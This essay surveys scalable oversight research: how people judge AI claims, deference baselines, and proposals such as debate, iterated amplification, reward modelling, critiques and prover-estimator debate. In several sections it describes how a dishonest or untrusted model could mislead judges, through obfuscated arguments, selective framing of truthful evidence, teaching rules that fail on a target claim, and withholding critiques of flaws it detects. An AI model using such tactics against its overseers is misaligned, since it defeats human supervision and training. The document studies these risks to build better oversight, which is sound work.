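# Whether people can learn enough from AI explanations to judge AI output

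## The question and how an answer can be measured

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task needs (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*). In that paper, supervision means labels, reward signals or critiques that stay reliable even when the model knows things its supervisors do not. Several proposed solutions keep a person as the *judge*, who decides whether a model's claim is right, and rely on a model to teach the judge what they need to know to decide. Researchers call this model *untrusted*, meaning that it is capable but its claims may be wrong or misleading.

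In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) put people in roughly this position with questions about Lojban, an invented language that hardly anyone speaks. One question is which of two Lojban sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differ only in using *klaku* or *krixa*. The answer from OpenAI's GPT-4 goes through the sentence phrase by phrase, gives *klaku* as the word for crying and *krixa* as the word for screaming, and picks the sentence with *klaku*. Participants know that the model is usually but not always correct. They have about twenty minutes for research online and must then say how likely the model is to be right.

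A participant can reach a verdict here in four ways that look the same from the outside. One who already speaks Lojban relies on prior knowledge and hardly needs the model. One who has followed the explanation may have learned a *concept*, a piece of knowledge that lets its holder classify or solve new cases. Here, the concept would be two words and some idea of how the sentence fits together. A third participant looks up both words in a dictionary and never thinks about the grammar. A fourth reasons that the model is usually right and accepts its answer. This is *deference*, which means adopting the model's answer because the model gave it.

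The differences show when the model is wrong. Suppose GPT-4 had swapped the two words. The Lojban speaker and the participant with the dictionary would notice, but the participant who defers would not. The participant who learned the words from the explanation would also miss the error, because the false claim follows from the false lesson. Learning from a teacher protects against that teacher's errors only if what the person learned applies beyond the sentence that taught it, for instance if a rule the person has mastered on other examples conflicts with the new claim.

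People can check some claims without understanding them. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organiser checking a model's claim that a long conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random, such as a certain speaker being free at a certain hour, and compares it with fixed records. If the schedule has a conflict, this check has at least a 1/J chance of exposing it, whatever the model replies, and further checks add to the evidence. For theorems, a proof assistant (a program that verifies formal proofs step by step) can do the checking. Zhang and colleagues separately bound the chance of ever accepting a false claim and the chance of accepting a true one before the judge's time runs out, and they allow for a human who sometimes makes mistakes when checking.

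Checks of this kind may be missing where people most want them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI's advantage over people probably lies less in raw computation than in knowing facts about the world that people have not learned. Even a superhuman AI is still a computer, so it is unlikely to solve the worst cases of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve such a problem, it has probably learned something about which cases occur in nature. If that is right, a judge will often face claims that rest on knowledge rather than on a long calculation, and will have to acquire some of that knowledge or find independent evidence.

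Developers use human verdicts both to train models and to check them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and training makes the kind of output they preferred more likely. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes this as common current practice, alongside feedback from other AI models. After training, developers use people's verdicts to help decide whether the model is fit for a task. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) defines scalable oversight only in terms of training, as providing accurate training supervision for increasingly powerful models.

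Mistaken verdicts can do disproportionate harm in training. Lechner and colleagues study a learner that never sees the true answers, only a judge's verdicts on debates in which two models contest a proposed answer. They construct problems on which the best deterministic learner makes at most d mistakes, however long it trains, if every verdict is sound. On the same problems, k corrupted verdicts force a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d × k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees labels, k bad labels add about k mistakes plus terms that grow more slowly. These are worst cases, and nobody knows how close real training comes to them, but they are a reason to care about which errors a judge lets through as well as how many.

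### One hundred claims and two judges

Suppose a model makes 100 claims, of which 90 are true. Judge A accepts all of them. Judge B rejects 4 of the true claims and 3 of the false ones. For comparison, the table includes a third judge, who rejects 7 claims at random.

| | True claims accepted (of 90) | False claims rejected (of 10) | Verdicts right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90 | 0 | 90 |
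| Judge B | 86 | 3 | 89 |
| Seven random rejections, on average | 83.7 | 0.7 | 84.4 |

Judge A scores higher but is useless as a supervisor, because the outcome would have been the same without a judge. Judge A's 90% is the *deference baseline*, the accuracy a judge would get by always accepting the model's answer. This baseline equals the model's own accuracy.

Judge B scores a point lower than Judge A but, unlike Judge A, shows *discrimination*, a tendency to accept the model's right claims more often than its wrong ones. Judge B accepts 96% of the true claims and 70% of the false ones. Three of the seven claims that Judge B rejects are false, against one in ten overall, so a rejection is evidence that a claim is false. Whether this makes up for the lower score depends on how bad each kind of error is. If accepting a falsehood is w times as bad as rejecting a truth, Judge A's errors have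 a total weight of 10w and Judge B's have 7w + 4, so Judge B does better when w exceeds 4/3. In oversight w will often be that high, because a wrongly rejected truth may need only a second look, while an accepted falsehood can end up in the model's training or in a decision.

How a judge compares with the baseline also depends on how often the model is right. With the same rates of acceptance and a model that is right half the time, Judge B gets about 63% right, against a baseline of 50%. With a model that is right 75% of the time, Judge B gets 79% right, against a baseline of 75%. Judge B's advantage disappears once the model's accuracy passes 87%, and with a model that is right 99% of the time, Judge B trails the baseline by four points, although the judge's ability has not changed. An experiment in which the model is wrong half the time therefore favors judges over deference, and its result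 does not carry over directly to a model that is nearly always right.

Signal detection theory gives statisticians a standard way to separate the two components. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as the detection of errors and use the theory to distinguish sensitivity, how well people can detect errors, from response bias, how readily they report an error given the same evidence. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use the theory to describe how people take advice. Sensitivity, written d′, is z(H) − z(F), where H is the rate at which a person accepts right advice, F is the rate at which they accept wrong advice, and z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. Bias is minus the average of z(H) and z(F), so a negative value means a general readiness to accept advice. Judge B has a d′ of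 about 1.2 and a bias of about −1.1, which indicates a moderate ability to tell right advice from wrong and a strong inclination to accept either.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, divide up the lost score instead. They ask how well an ideally rational person with the same information would do, and how well that person would do if forced to follow the AI as often as the real one did. In a simplified version for Judge B, the ideal judge is all-knowing and scores 100. An ideal judge who can reject only seven claims, as Judge B did, scores 97. Judge B scores 89, losing three points by rejecting too few claims and eight by rejecting the wrong ones. Guo and colleagues also set the minimum standard for a human–AI team at the better of two policies, always following the AI or always following the human's own first judgement. The first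 policy, the deference baseline, is stricter whenever the model is more accurate than the person, which is the case that matters for scalable oversight.

Real experiments produce the same pattern as the invented one. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people decide whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 on listings chosen so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. One group saw only the overall advice. Another also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and on the technical data, with an explanation for each. Accuracy was 61.8% in the group with the least information and 66.9% in the group with the most, which looks like a success for explanation. But the share of wrong advice that people rejected was lower in the better-informed group, 35.4% against 43.8%. The gap between how often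 people accepted right and wrong advice was nearly the same in both groups, about 12 and 13 percentage points. People with more information mostly said yes more often, and since the advice was usually right, their scores rose. They would have scored 75% by accepting everything. (Across all four groups in the experiment, the differences in rejection of wrong advice were small enough to be chance. The firmer finding is that discrimination did not detectably improve.)

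People can also trust AI too little. Berger and colleagues pooled more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, on matters such as skin lesions, faked videos and hotel reviews. When the AI contradicted a person's first judgement and was right, people switched to its answer 34% of the time. When it contradicted them and was wrong, they kept their first answer 80% of the time. People had some ability to tell good advice from bad, though not much, and they missed many correct answers because they were generally reluctant to take advice. On most of these tasks, people had a view of their own to fall back on, which a participant who knows no Lojban lacks.

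Researchers who study advice-taking call their goal *appropriate reliance*. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) use the term to mean telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. Of the 22 experiments they review that set out to measure appropriate reliance, 16 report the accuracy of final decisions, which cannot show it alone. Most also report a more informative measure, such as how often people accepted wrong advice. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) raises a related problem for the design of AI tools, because equal performance can hide a change in how much evidence people want before they decide.

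Discrimination does not prove that a judge learned anything from the explanations. Suppose a judge already knows the answers to 20 of the 100 claims, two of them false, and accepts the other 80 on trust. This judge gets 92 right, beats the deference baseline and catches two errors without using the explanations. Recchia and colleagues suspect that this strategy (answer if you know, otherwise defer) explains part of an encouraging earlier result with human–model teams. The strategy is sensible, but it stops working as models come to know everything their judges know. Because prior knowledge can be mistaken for learning, there is reason to record people's judgements before they see the AI's advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did.

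### Four requirements

A plan that depends on teaching the judge can work only if four conditions are met. Each is harder to meet than the one before, and people often mistake evidence that one is met for evidence that the next is too.

1. People acquire the concept. After the explanation they have a piece of knowledge that they lacked before, and not just a feeling of having understood.
2. They apply it unaided to new cases. *Learning*, in the sense that matters here, is improvement on new cases, shown without the AI's help, after instruction. Use of the concept on cases or topics that nobody taught is *transfer*.
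3. They use it to reject the teacher's own false claims.
4. All this still holds when the teacher chooses what to teach and knows far more than they do.

Testing participants without the AI distinguishes learning from deference. A participant who gets the next Lojban sentence right with GPT-4's answer on the screen may be copying it, which isn't possible when the screen is blank.

A student who scores well on such a test may still fail to reject the teacher's errors. The student may have mastered a rule but defer to an expert who appears to break it. The false claim may also fall just outside what the student learned, or the lesson itself may have contained the error, as with the swapped Lojban words. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept confident, plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little about the subject to object. To test for this, an experimenter has to include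 cases in which the teacher is wrong and report them separately, because ten such cases have little effect on an average over 100 claims.

The last requirement concerns a teacher that can choose what to show the judge and how to frame it. Such a teacher can mislead without lying. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that the framing of truthful evidence affects how a judge interprets it, so a procedure may verify the right proposition and still leave the judge with an interpretation that the model selected. A model that picks the examples can also teach a rule that holds on all of them but fails on the claim it wants the judge to accept. The judge can't rely on catching such a model in a contradiction. Some participants in a study by Recchia and colleagues caught a weaker model that way, but the researchers expect the method to fail against a model that deceives competently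 or is consistently mistaken. Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee for random checks that holds against any strategy the model might adopt, but an experiment with human learners can only sample the strategies its designers thought of, and a teacher that knows far more than the designers may have others.

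## What oversight proposals ask a human judge to learn

Proposals for scalable oversight differ in how much the judge has to understand, and an invented case makes them easier to compare. A model claims that a new drug for high blood pressure is safe for adults to take for years. Its evidence is animal studies, chemical data and a trial of 3,000 patients in which nobody suffered liver damage. The claim is false because a single liver enzyme breaks the drug down, and in people who inherit a slow form of it, the drug builds up and injures the liver of one in fifty. The trial took place in a country where the slow form is rare, so only 11 of the patients had it. The judge is intelligent and can do arithmetic but has never studied pharmacology.

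### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI debaters compete to persuade a human judge. Both see the question and state an answer, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge then picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. Developers train the model by having it play this zero-sum game against itself. After training, they can skip the debate and take the model's answer.

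The proposal depends on it being harder to lie in a debate than to refute a lie. The full case for and against the drug is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters are strong and each chooses the arguments most likely to win, the result of that one path is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot assess a champion's move but can see who has more points after two champions finish a game.

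In the drug case, one debater says that the drug is safe and the other says that it endangers people with the slow enzyme. The first argues that no such patient in the trial had liver damage. The second quotes the trial report to show that there were 11 such patients. The judge can check the quotation, but to see why the number matters, the judge also has to understand the statistical point that a harmful drug may injure no one in a small group. If the drug injures one in fifty people with the slow enzyme, there is an 80% chance that a group of 11 would show no injuries. The judge doesn't need an explanation of anything the debaters don't dispute, such as the chemistry and the animal studies.

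A debater could probably teach that idea in two sentences. Irving and colleagues discuss several harder cases. A judge who does not grasp probability would first have to accept that probabilistic reasoning is sound, and more advanced arguments may rely on methods that nobody alive knows. Judging a drug's safety also usually means weighing many weak pieces of evidence, while a debate pursues only one. One debater can sum up the evidence and let the other attack any part of the summary. This works when the pieces combine by something as simple as addition, but may not work in general.

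Judges can sometimes check an inference without knowing what its terms mean. Suppose a debater argues that every substrate of the enzyme builds up in people with the slow form, that the drug is a substrate, and that the drug therefore builds up in them. Someone who doesn't know what a substrate is can still see that the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues give a similar example from an abstract branch of mathematics, which they expect to leave readers uneasy. They don't know whether people can check such inferences reliably, or whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical. People also tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a judge who is sure that large trials catch every danger may not follow the debate to its end.

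A judge must also learn the rules of debate. A debater who makes one convincing point and one misleading point should lose, which many people may find unnatural. Judges should also reward a debater who admits that the evidence cannot settle the question and successfully defends that admission. This may be the best answer available to a model that has only the trial data. Irving and colleagues consider honest ignorance an acceptable way for debate to fail, whereas successful lies could be disastrous.

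Irving and colleagues used a small image classifier as the judge in their own experiment. Two debaters each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten numeral, six in all. The classifier identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When an honest debater and a liar chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The classifier had been trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few pixels. It learned nothing during the debates, which only gave it better-chosen evidence. The experiment is therefore evidence about judges who already have the relevant concept, which the judge in the drug case may not have.

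### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, in which a person splits a question into smaller ones, sends each to a copy of the model, and combines the answers, rather than judging a finished argument. The model then learns to predict the combined answer. At first the model's answers are random, so the person can handle only questions simple enough to answer without help. Once the model has learned to answer those, the person can use it on slightly harder questions, and so on. If all goes well, the final model approximates a vast team of copies of the person. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

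For the drug, the person might ask what the animal studies found, how the body removes the drug, and how much it lowers blood pressure. Each question can be split again. The person has to know which questions bear on safety and how the answers fit together, but never has to read the whole file or know how a copy reached its answer. Combining the answers includes value judgements, such as how much risk to the liver to accept for a given amount of protection from strokes.

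The plan fails here if nobody asks whether the drug behaves differently in different people, because every answer the person receives may be true and the combined answer will still wrongly be "safe". Christiano and colleagues suggest that a capable model could eventually propose the subquestions too, but then somebody has to judge whether its list is complete. Irving and colleagues see an apparent advantage for debate here, because a debater who wins by finding the flaw will bring up the slow enzyme whether or not the person thought of it. They add that amplification could gain the same advantage if developers trained its question-asking part to expose inconsistent answers.

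Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. A hand-written algorithm took the person's place and supplied guidance on between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per task. They say this doesn't show whether people can break up interesting real-world questions. They are optimistic because human organisations often outperform individuals, and because the collaboration only has to do somewhat better than a single copy of the model.

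### Recursive reward modelling and critiques

A reward model predicts how a person would rate an outcome, and developers train an agent using those predictions as the reward. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, propose training agents this way in stages. People first train agents on tasks whose results they can rate alone. Those agents then help people rate the results of a harder task, and the process repeats with harder tasks. To rate a fantasy novel, for example, a person could rely on assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose.

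The approach assumes that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues name an exception: yes-or-no questions such as "Is this drug safe?", where checking the answer is no easier than finding it. They respond that the person can also demand an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. The plan then depends again on how well people can judge explanations.

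In the drug case, the agent would write a long safety report, and assistants would do tasks such as checking its statistics and summarising the animal studies. The person can leave the details of each check to an assistant but needs to know everything that deserves checking. Leike and colleagues require the list of checks to be exhaustive, because training may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. If no assistant looks at who took part in the trial, an agent that also plans trials has no reason to avoid recruiting in places where the slow enzyme is rare. One agent could propose the list and another could look for gaps in it.

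As tasks get harder, the person does a smaller share of the evaluation and leaves more to assistants they have come to trust. This deference is part of the design, and it is reasonable if the assistants deserve the trust. But Leike and colleagues don't know whether small mistakes by one agent lead to larger ones in the next.

Critiques are a simple form of such assistance. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to point out flaws in summaries. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the setting was a video game. People who had the model's help found about 50% more flaws than people who looked alone. They were also about 50% more likely to find a flaw that the summary's author had planted.

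Most of what the assisted people reported came directly from the model's critiques, so the experiment shows that people could use criticism, but not whether they became better critics. A critique also requires less of the judge than a full explanation does. If the critique is that the report never gives separate results for people with the slow enzyme, the judge can search the report and confirm that those results are missing, though they still need some idea of why the omission matters. The greater danger is that the model detects a flaw but gives no critique of it. Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that models' ability to explain flaws caught up with their ability to detect them as the models grew, so a judge who receives no critique can't conclude that the model detected no flaws.

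### Imitative generalisation

Of these proposals, imitative generalisation requires the person to learn the most. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, presents it as a simplified version of an idea by Paul Christiano, and as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Barnes worries that plans that look good can easily deceive an overseer who lacks the model's knowledge. The proposed method therefore searches for notes that would let a person judge well on their own.

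1. Developers collect past drugs whose effects they know and new drugs whose effects they don't.
2. People rate how plausible various candidate notes are. They also estimate how likely each past drug's known outcome would be if the notes were true. Models learn to predict both kinds of rating.
3. A search finds the notes z with the highest total of log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z). Here P(z) is the plausibility of the notes, and the sum runs over past drugs x with outcomes y.
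4. People use the winning notes to judge a sample of new drugs, and a model learns to predict their verdicts on the rest.

Barnes's example is a set of dog photographs in which every husky stands on snow. Two rules identify the huskies in these photographs equally well. One looks for white pixels at the bottom of the picture, and the other looks for a large, fluffy dog that resembles a wolf. People find the second rule far more plausible, so it is selected, and it still works when a husky stands on grass.

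A less plausible note can still win if it improves predictions enough. Suppose there are 100 past drugs and two candidate notes. Note A is that any drug with a large, clean trial is safe. Note B is that a clean trial reveals little about people who were missing from it. If people using either note give each drug's true outcome a probability of 0.9, the notes score the same on the data. If people also find B a hundred times as plausible, B wins by 4.6 points (the natural logarithm of 100). But if people using note A give each true outcome a probability of 0.95, A gains 5.4 points and wins. That could happen if few of the past drugs resembled the new one.

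The person must understand the notes well enough to apply them to new cases, which is the second of the four requirements above. They don't need to see the mass of data behind the notes. Barnes also describes a version in which the notes are a neural network with labeled parts. A person could use a part that detects fluffy coats without knowing how it works, as long as the label is right.

One attraction of the scheme is that notes score well only if they improve people's predictions, so sounding good isn't enough. But if people can't absorb an important idea, notes that contain it will score poorly, and the model may have information that its overseers lack. Barnes doubts that text can convey everything. Explaining dog breeds in words is probably much harder than showing examples, and it is unclear how to help a person follow instructions about protein folding. Explaining a drug's effect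 on the liver may be more like explaining protein folding than dog breeds.

### Rating assistance

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, tries a more modest division of labour that combines two methods. In *hybridization*, people and an AI rater work separately, and a rule determines whose verdict counts. In *rater assistance*, people see material from the AI before they decide. The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. The AI rater searched the web and produced 50 verdicts on each sentence, and its confidence was the share that agreed with the most common verdict. People decided when that confidence was 62% or lower.

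The AI rater alone was right 87.7% of the time, which is also the accuracy a person would get by always accepting its verdict. People working alone were right 75.1% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people. Using people's verdicts on those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving those people search results and quotations from web pages raised it to 91.3%.

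On the low-confidence sentences, individuals who saw only search results and quotations did better than unaided ones when the AI was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong, with no detectable gain overall. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer.

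In a later round with the same pool of raters, individuals working alone scored 82.7%. Search results and quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full analysis with its verdicts and confidence now lowered their scores. The raters had become better fact-checkers, but because they had already done both assisted and unassisted rounds, it is unclear from this design whether they learned from the AI or from practice.

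People need to understand only the cases that reach them, but they can't correct errors in the rest. The accuracies that Jain and colleagues report imply that the AI rater made about 236 errors, about 111 of them among the 280 sentences that people judged. Nobody checked the other 125, so even perfect human raters would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. In the drug case, an AI rater that checks the report sentence by sentence might confidently and correctly approve the statement that no patient suffered liver damage. The report's mistake is in what it infers from that fact, so the human judge might never see it.

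In an online post about this research, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue that people will still be needed for questions of value, such as whether a drug's benefit justifies its risk. A reader objected that people's answers shift with context, and that a capable AI could predict what a committee would decide. Bridgers and colleagues replied that checking the prediction would still require some form of human input.

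### Experiments on people

All these plans depend on facts about human reasoning that their inventors did not have. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, make this argument mainly about debate but apply it to the other methods too. They suspect that debate amplifies the judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. A judge who is biased but willing to reconsider could reach better verdicts than they could alone, while a judge who welcomes agreeable falsehoods would train debaters to supply them. A threshold of ability may separate the two outcomes. Irving and Askell call this an intuition, and say that the threshold could vary by question and that nobody knows which side of it people are on.

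"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019) proposed testing debate through experiments in which people play the debaters as well as the judge, so that research would not have to wait for a model that could hold a serious debate in ordinary language. The experimenter must know the true answer, the false answer must be plausible, and the debaters must know more than the judge. The judge also needs some facts to check, since people can't usefully debate the result of a coin flip that the judge will never see.

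Irving and Askell ran an informal trial in which two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who sided with the one who was lying. The layperson had misunderstood the question, but the honest expert didn't realize this and never corrected the mistake. In the next debate, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout. One trial proves little, but it illustrates a problem for any plan that relies on teaching, because a teacher who can't tell what the pupil has misunderstood may explain the wrong thing.

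Irving and Askell distinguish the ability to judge arguments from knowledge of a subject. They suggest that skill at weighing arguments might carry over to other fields, even though expertise often doesn't. In forecasting research they cite, brief training in probability still improved people's predictions a year or two later. If judging is similar, the judge in the drug case could prepare by learning to ask who was missing from a study, and would need to learn less about enzymes from the model. Irving and Askell want experiments to test, among other things, whether judging skill transfers this way.

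### If the problem is mostly time

The plans seem less demanding if people could eventually understand the model's work. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, considers this the more central case. An AI may take many actions that people could assess individually with enough time, but there are too many to assess them all this way. Oversight methods then help people reach better verdicts per hour of work. The judge only has to know how good the proposed solution is, not what the best one would be. Shlegeris expects much of the risk to come from early models that are not much smarter than people, and doubts that a project would fail to recognize their dangerous actions if it spent its whole budget on checking them.

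Theoretical work on debate has also tried to reduce the work that oversight requires. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) reduces the computation an honest debater needs, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that a judge needs to inspect only a logarithmic number of bits.

Suppose the judge could fully understand the claim about the drug after 40 hours of study, and there are 200 such claims. Studying them all would take 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. A judge who has half an hour per claim decides knowing no more about enzymes than someone who could never understand them, and is as easy to mislead. The judge therefore still needs to learn quickly from a model's explanation. Shlegeris notes that developers might be able to spend more on each verdict if larger models learn from fewer of them, which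 would reduce the time pressure but not remove it.

People can find out how well the quick method works by studying a few claims for the full 40 hours and comparing the results with the half-hour verdicts. Such an audit finds common errors more easily than rare ones. If 10 of the 200 half-hour verdicts are wrong, checking 10 random claims takes 400 hours and has about a 59% chance of missing all the errors.

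Transfer also saves time when many claims depend on the same idea. If all 200 claims involve enzymes that vary between people, a judge who spends 40 hours learning about those enzymes has spent 12 minutes per claim. A judge who needs a different idea for each claim gets no such saving and has to rely on checks or trust.

More time also helps only if the evidence exists. The trial had 11 patients with the slow enzyme, so the judge could study it for a year without learning how often the drug would harm such people, and someone would have to run another trial to find out.

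## Theoretical arguments about judges who know less than the model

All of these plans depend on checking an answer being easier than finding it, and arithmetic offers clear cases. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone who hears "83 and 97" can confirm the answer with one multiplication. Computer scientists use the name P for the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps. NP is the class where it can check a "yes" in a reasonable number of steps once someone supplies the right evidence. ("Reasonable" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question.)

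Irving and colleagues use such classes to measure how much debate could expand the range of problems a judge can decide. A judge who answers alone can handle problems in P, and a judge who checks one model's answer can handle problems in NP. Each further round of argument and reply lets the judge handle a class that appears to be harder than the last. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, perfectly played debates can settle every problem in PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

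One of their examples is counting the prime numbers up to, say, a trillion. The first debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the second debater says which. The first debater then splits that half in the same way. After about 40 rounds the two disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge does some subtractions and one test instead of a trillion tests, and learns nothing about primes that would help with another question. If human oversight worked like this, a judge with one small skill could supervise a far more capable model without learning what it knows.

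However, the theorem assumes that the judge is an algorithm that never makes a mistake, and that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues offer the result as an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

Later work drops some of these assumptions. In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the debaters' computing power, but the honest debater can still win with little more work than solving the problem would take. An algorithm runs the debate, and a person occasionally supplies a judgement. The number of judgements stays constant as the task grows, so a person might read a few sentences of a contract whether it has ten pages or a thousand. However, the debaters must write out the full argument in terms that a person could judge.

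This theory models the person as an *oracle*, a black box that returns an answer to any question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend their results to oracles whose answers vary at random, but random errors are easier to correct than shared ones. If each of nine people independently has an 80% chance of judging a sentence correctly, their majority is right 98% of the time. But if 80% of people share a misconception, such as that a large trial without injuries proves a drug safe for everyone, a majority of nine will be wrong 98% of the time. The theory also leaves out teaching, since nothing a debater explains can make an oracle better at the next question.

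### Flaws that neither side can find

The assumption of unlimited computing power turned out to matter. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem.

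Their simplest illustration comes from cryptography. It uses a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and the example assumes that nobody can find them in a practical time. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime and gives two subclaims: it has no prime factor below some value X, and none above X. At least one subclaim is false. But the debater can split the range again and again, and an opponent who could always tell which subclaim to attack would be able to find the factors.

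The honest debater can offer a proof that the quick test works. The dishonest one can then reply that this proof also contains an error that they can't find. The judge now has two long arguments, and each debater claims that the other's contains an error without saying where. Every step the judge samples from the honest argument is right, and so is nearly every step from the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge might see through this case because the two arguments look so different. They found no such difference in their physics debates. The dishonest debater would pick a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if it were wrong, and then argue from it. A debater who does this many times either ends up defending something true or collects enough reasonable-looking falsehoods to support almost anything. Honest arguments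 were also unwieldy. Two had reached about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on a final step.

When a judge can check only part of an argument, the chance of catching a false conclusion depends on how many steps must be wrong to make it false. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge can check 20 of them at random. If a single wrong step is enough to make the conclusion false, the judge has a 2% chance of finding it. If at least 100 steps must be wrong, the judge has about an 88% chance of finding an error.

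Barnes and Christiano trace the problem to how experts know things. An expert may be justified in being 90% sure of an answer because of concepts formed over many cases, yet have no reasonably short argument that a layperson could check step by step. A model that has to argue in the layperson's terms can't use the concepts that made the answer easy to find, and it may be unable to spot errors in the long argument it has to make instead. Teaching the judge those concepts would shorten the argument, but the judge would have to take them partly on trust, because the expert relies on them from experience, not proof.

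### Arguments that survive small errors

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only assigns them probabilities. The prover picks a subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The models then repeat the process on that subclaim, and so on, until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. The prover earns points in proportion to the estimator's error and loses points for betting in the wrong direction.

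Suppose an obfuscated argument has ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator assigns each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, but no chance that all ten are true. If the prover bets that one of the 90% figures is too low, it gains 0.1 points when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. The bet gains nothing on average, so the estimator defeats the argument by giving accurate probabilities.

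This puts honest provers at a disadvantage. Suppose a correct argument has 100 steps, all of them necessary. A dishonest estimator can claim that exactly one step is false and that every step is equally suspect. It then rates each step 99% likely and the conclusion impossible, and the prover can't show an error of more than one percentage point in any step. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of changing. A chain of 100 necessary steps has a ρ of 100. If 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works and the claim is that most do, ten of the 40 findings, or a quarter, would have to be overturned to remove the majority, so ρ is 4.

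A prover whose only arguments are unstable loses on average, even when it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer kind of failure, since false claims still don't win. They suggest checking mathematical subclaims with proof-checking software and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The theorem also holds only on average over many questions, so the result on any one question can still be wrong. The bound on the estimator's work grows with 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of subclaims per round. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. The proof constructs the estimator using the true answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists, but training would still have to find one. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem that came from how the first version defined stability.

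Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, get a guarantee for every individual question, with simpler rules under which honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. The second debater can either win by showing that the first debater's argument is too sensitive to small errors, or pick a subclaim at random and continue the debate from there. Suppose the first debater says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim. If there is no majority, at least 17 of the 66 must be misdescribed, so a random pick has about a one in four chance of hitting a falsehood. If the first debater says that 50 of 99 papers support it, the second debater wins by pointing out that one error would change the result. With three levels of subclaims and a ρ of 4, the second debater needs on the order of 64 debates to catch a lie, while the full argument would have almost a million final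 subclaims.

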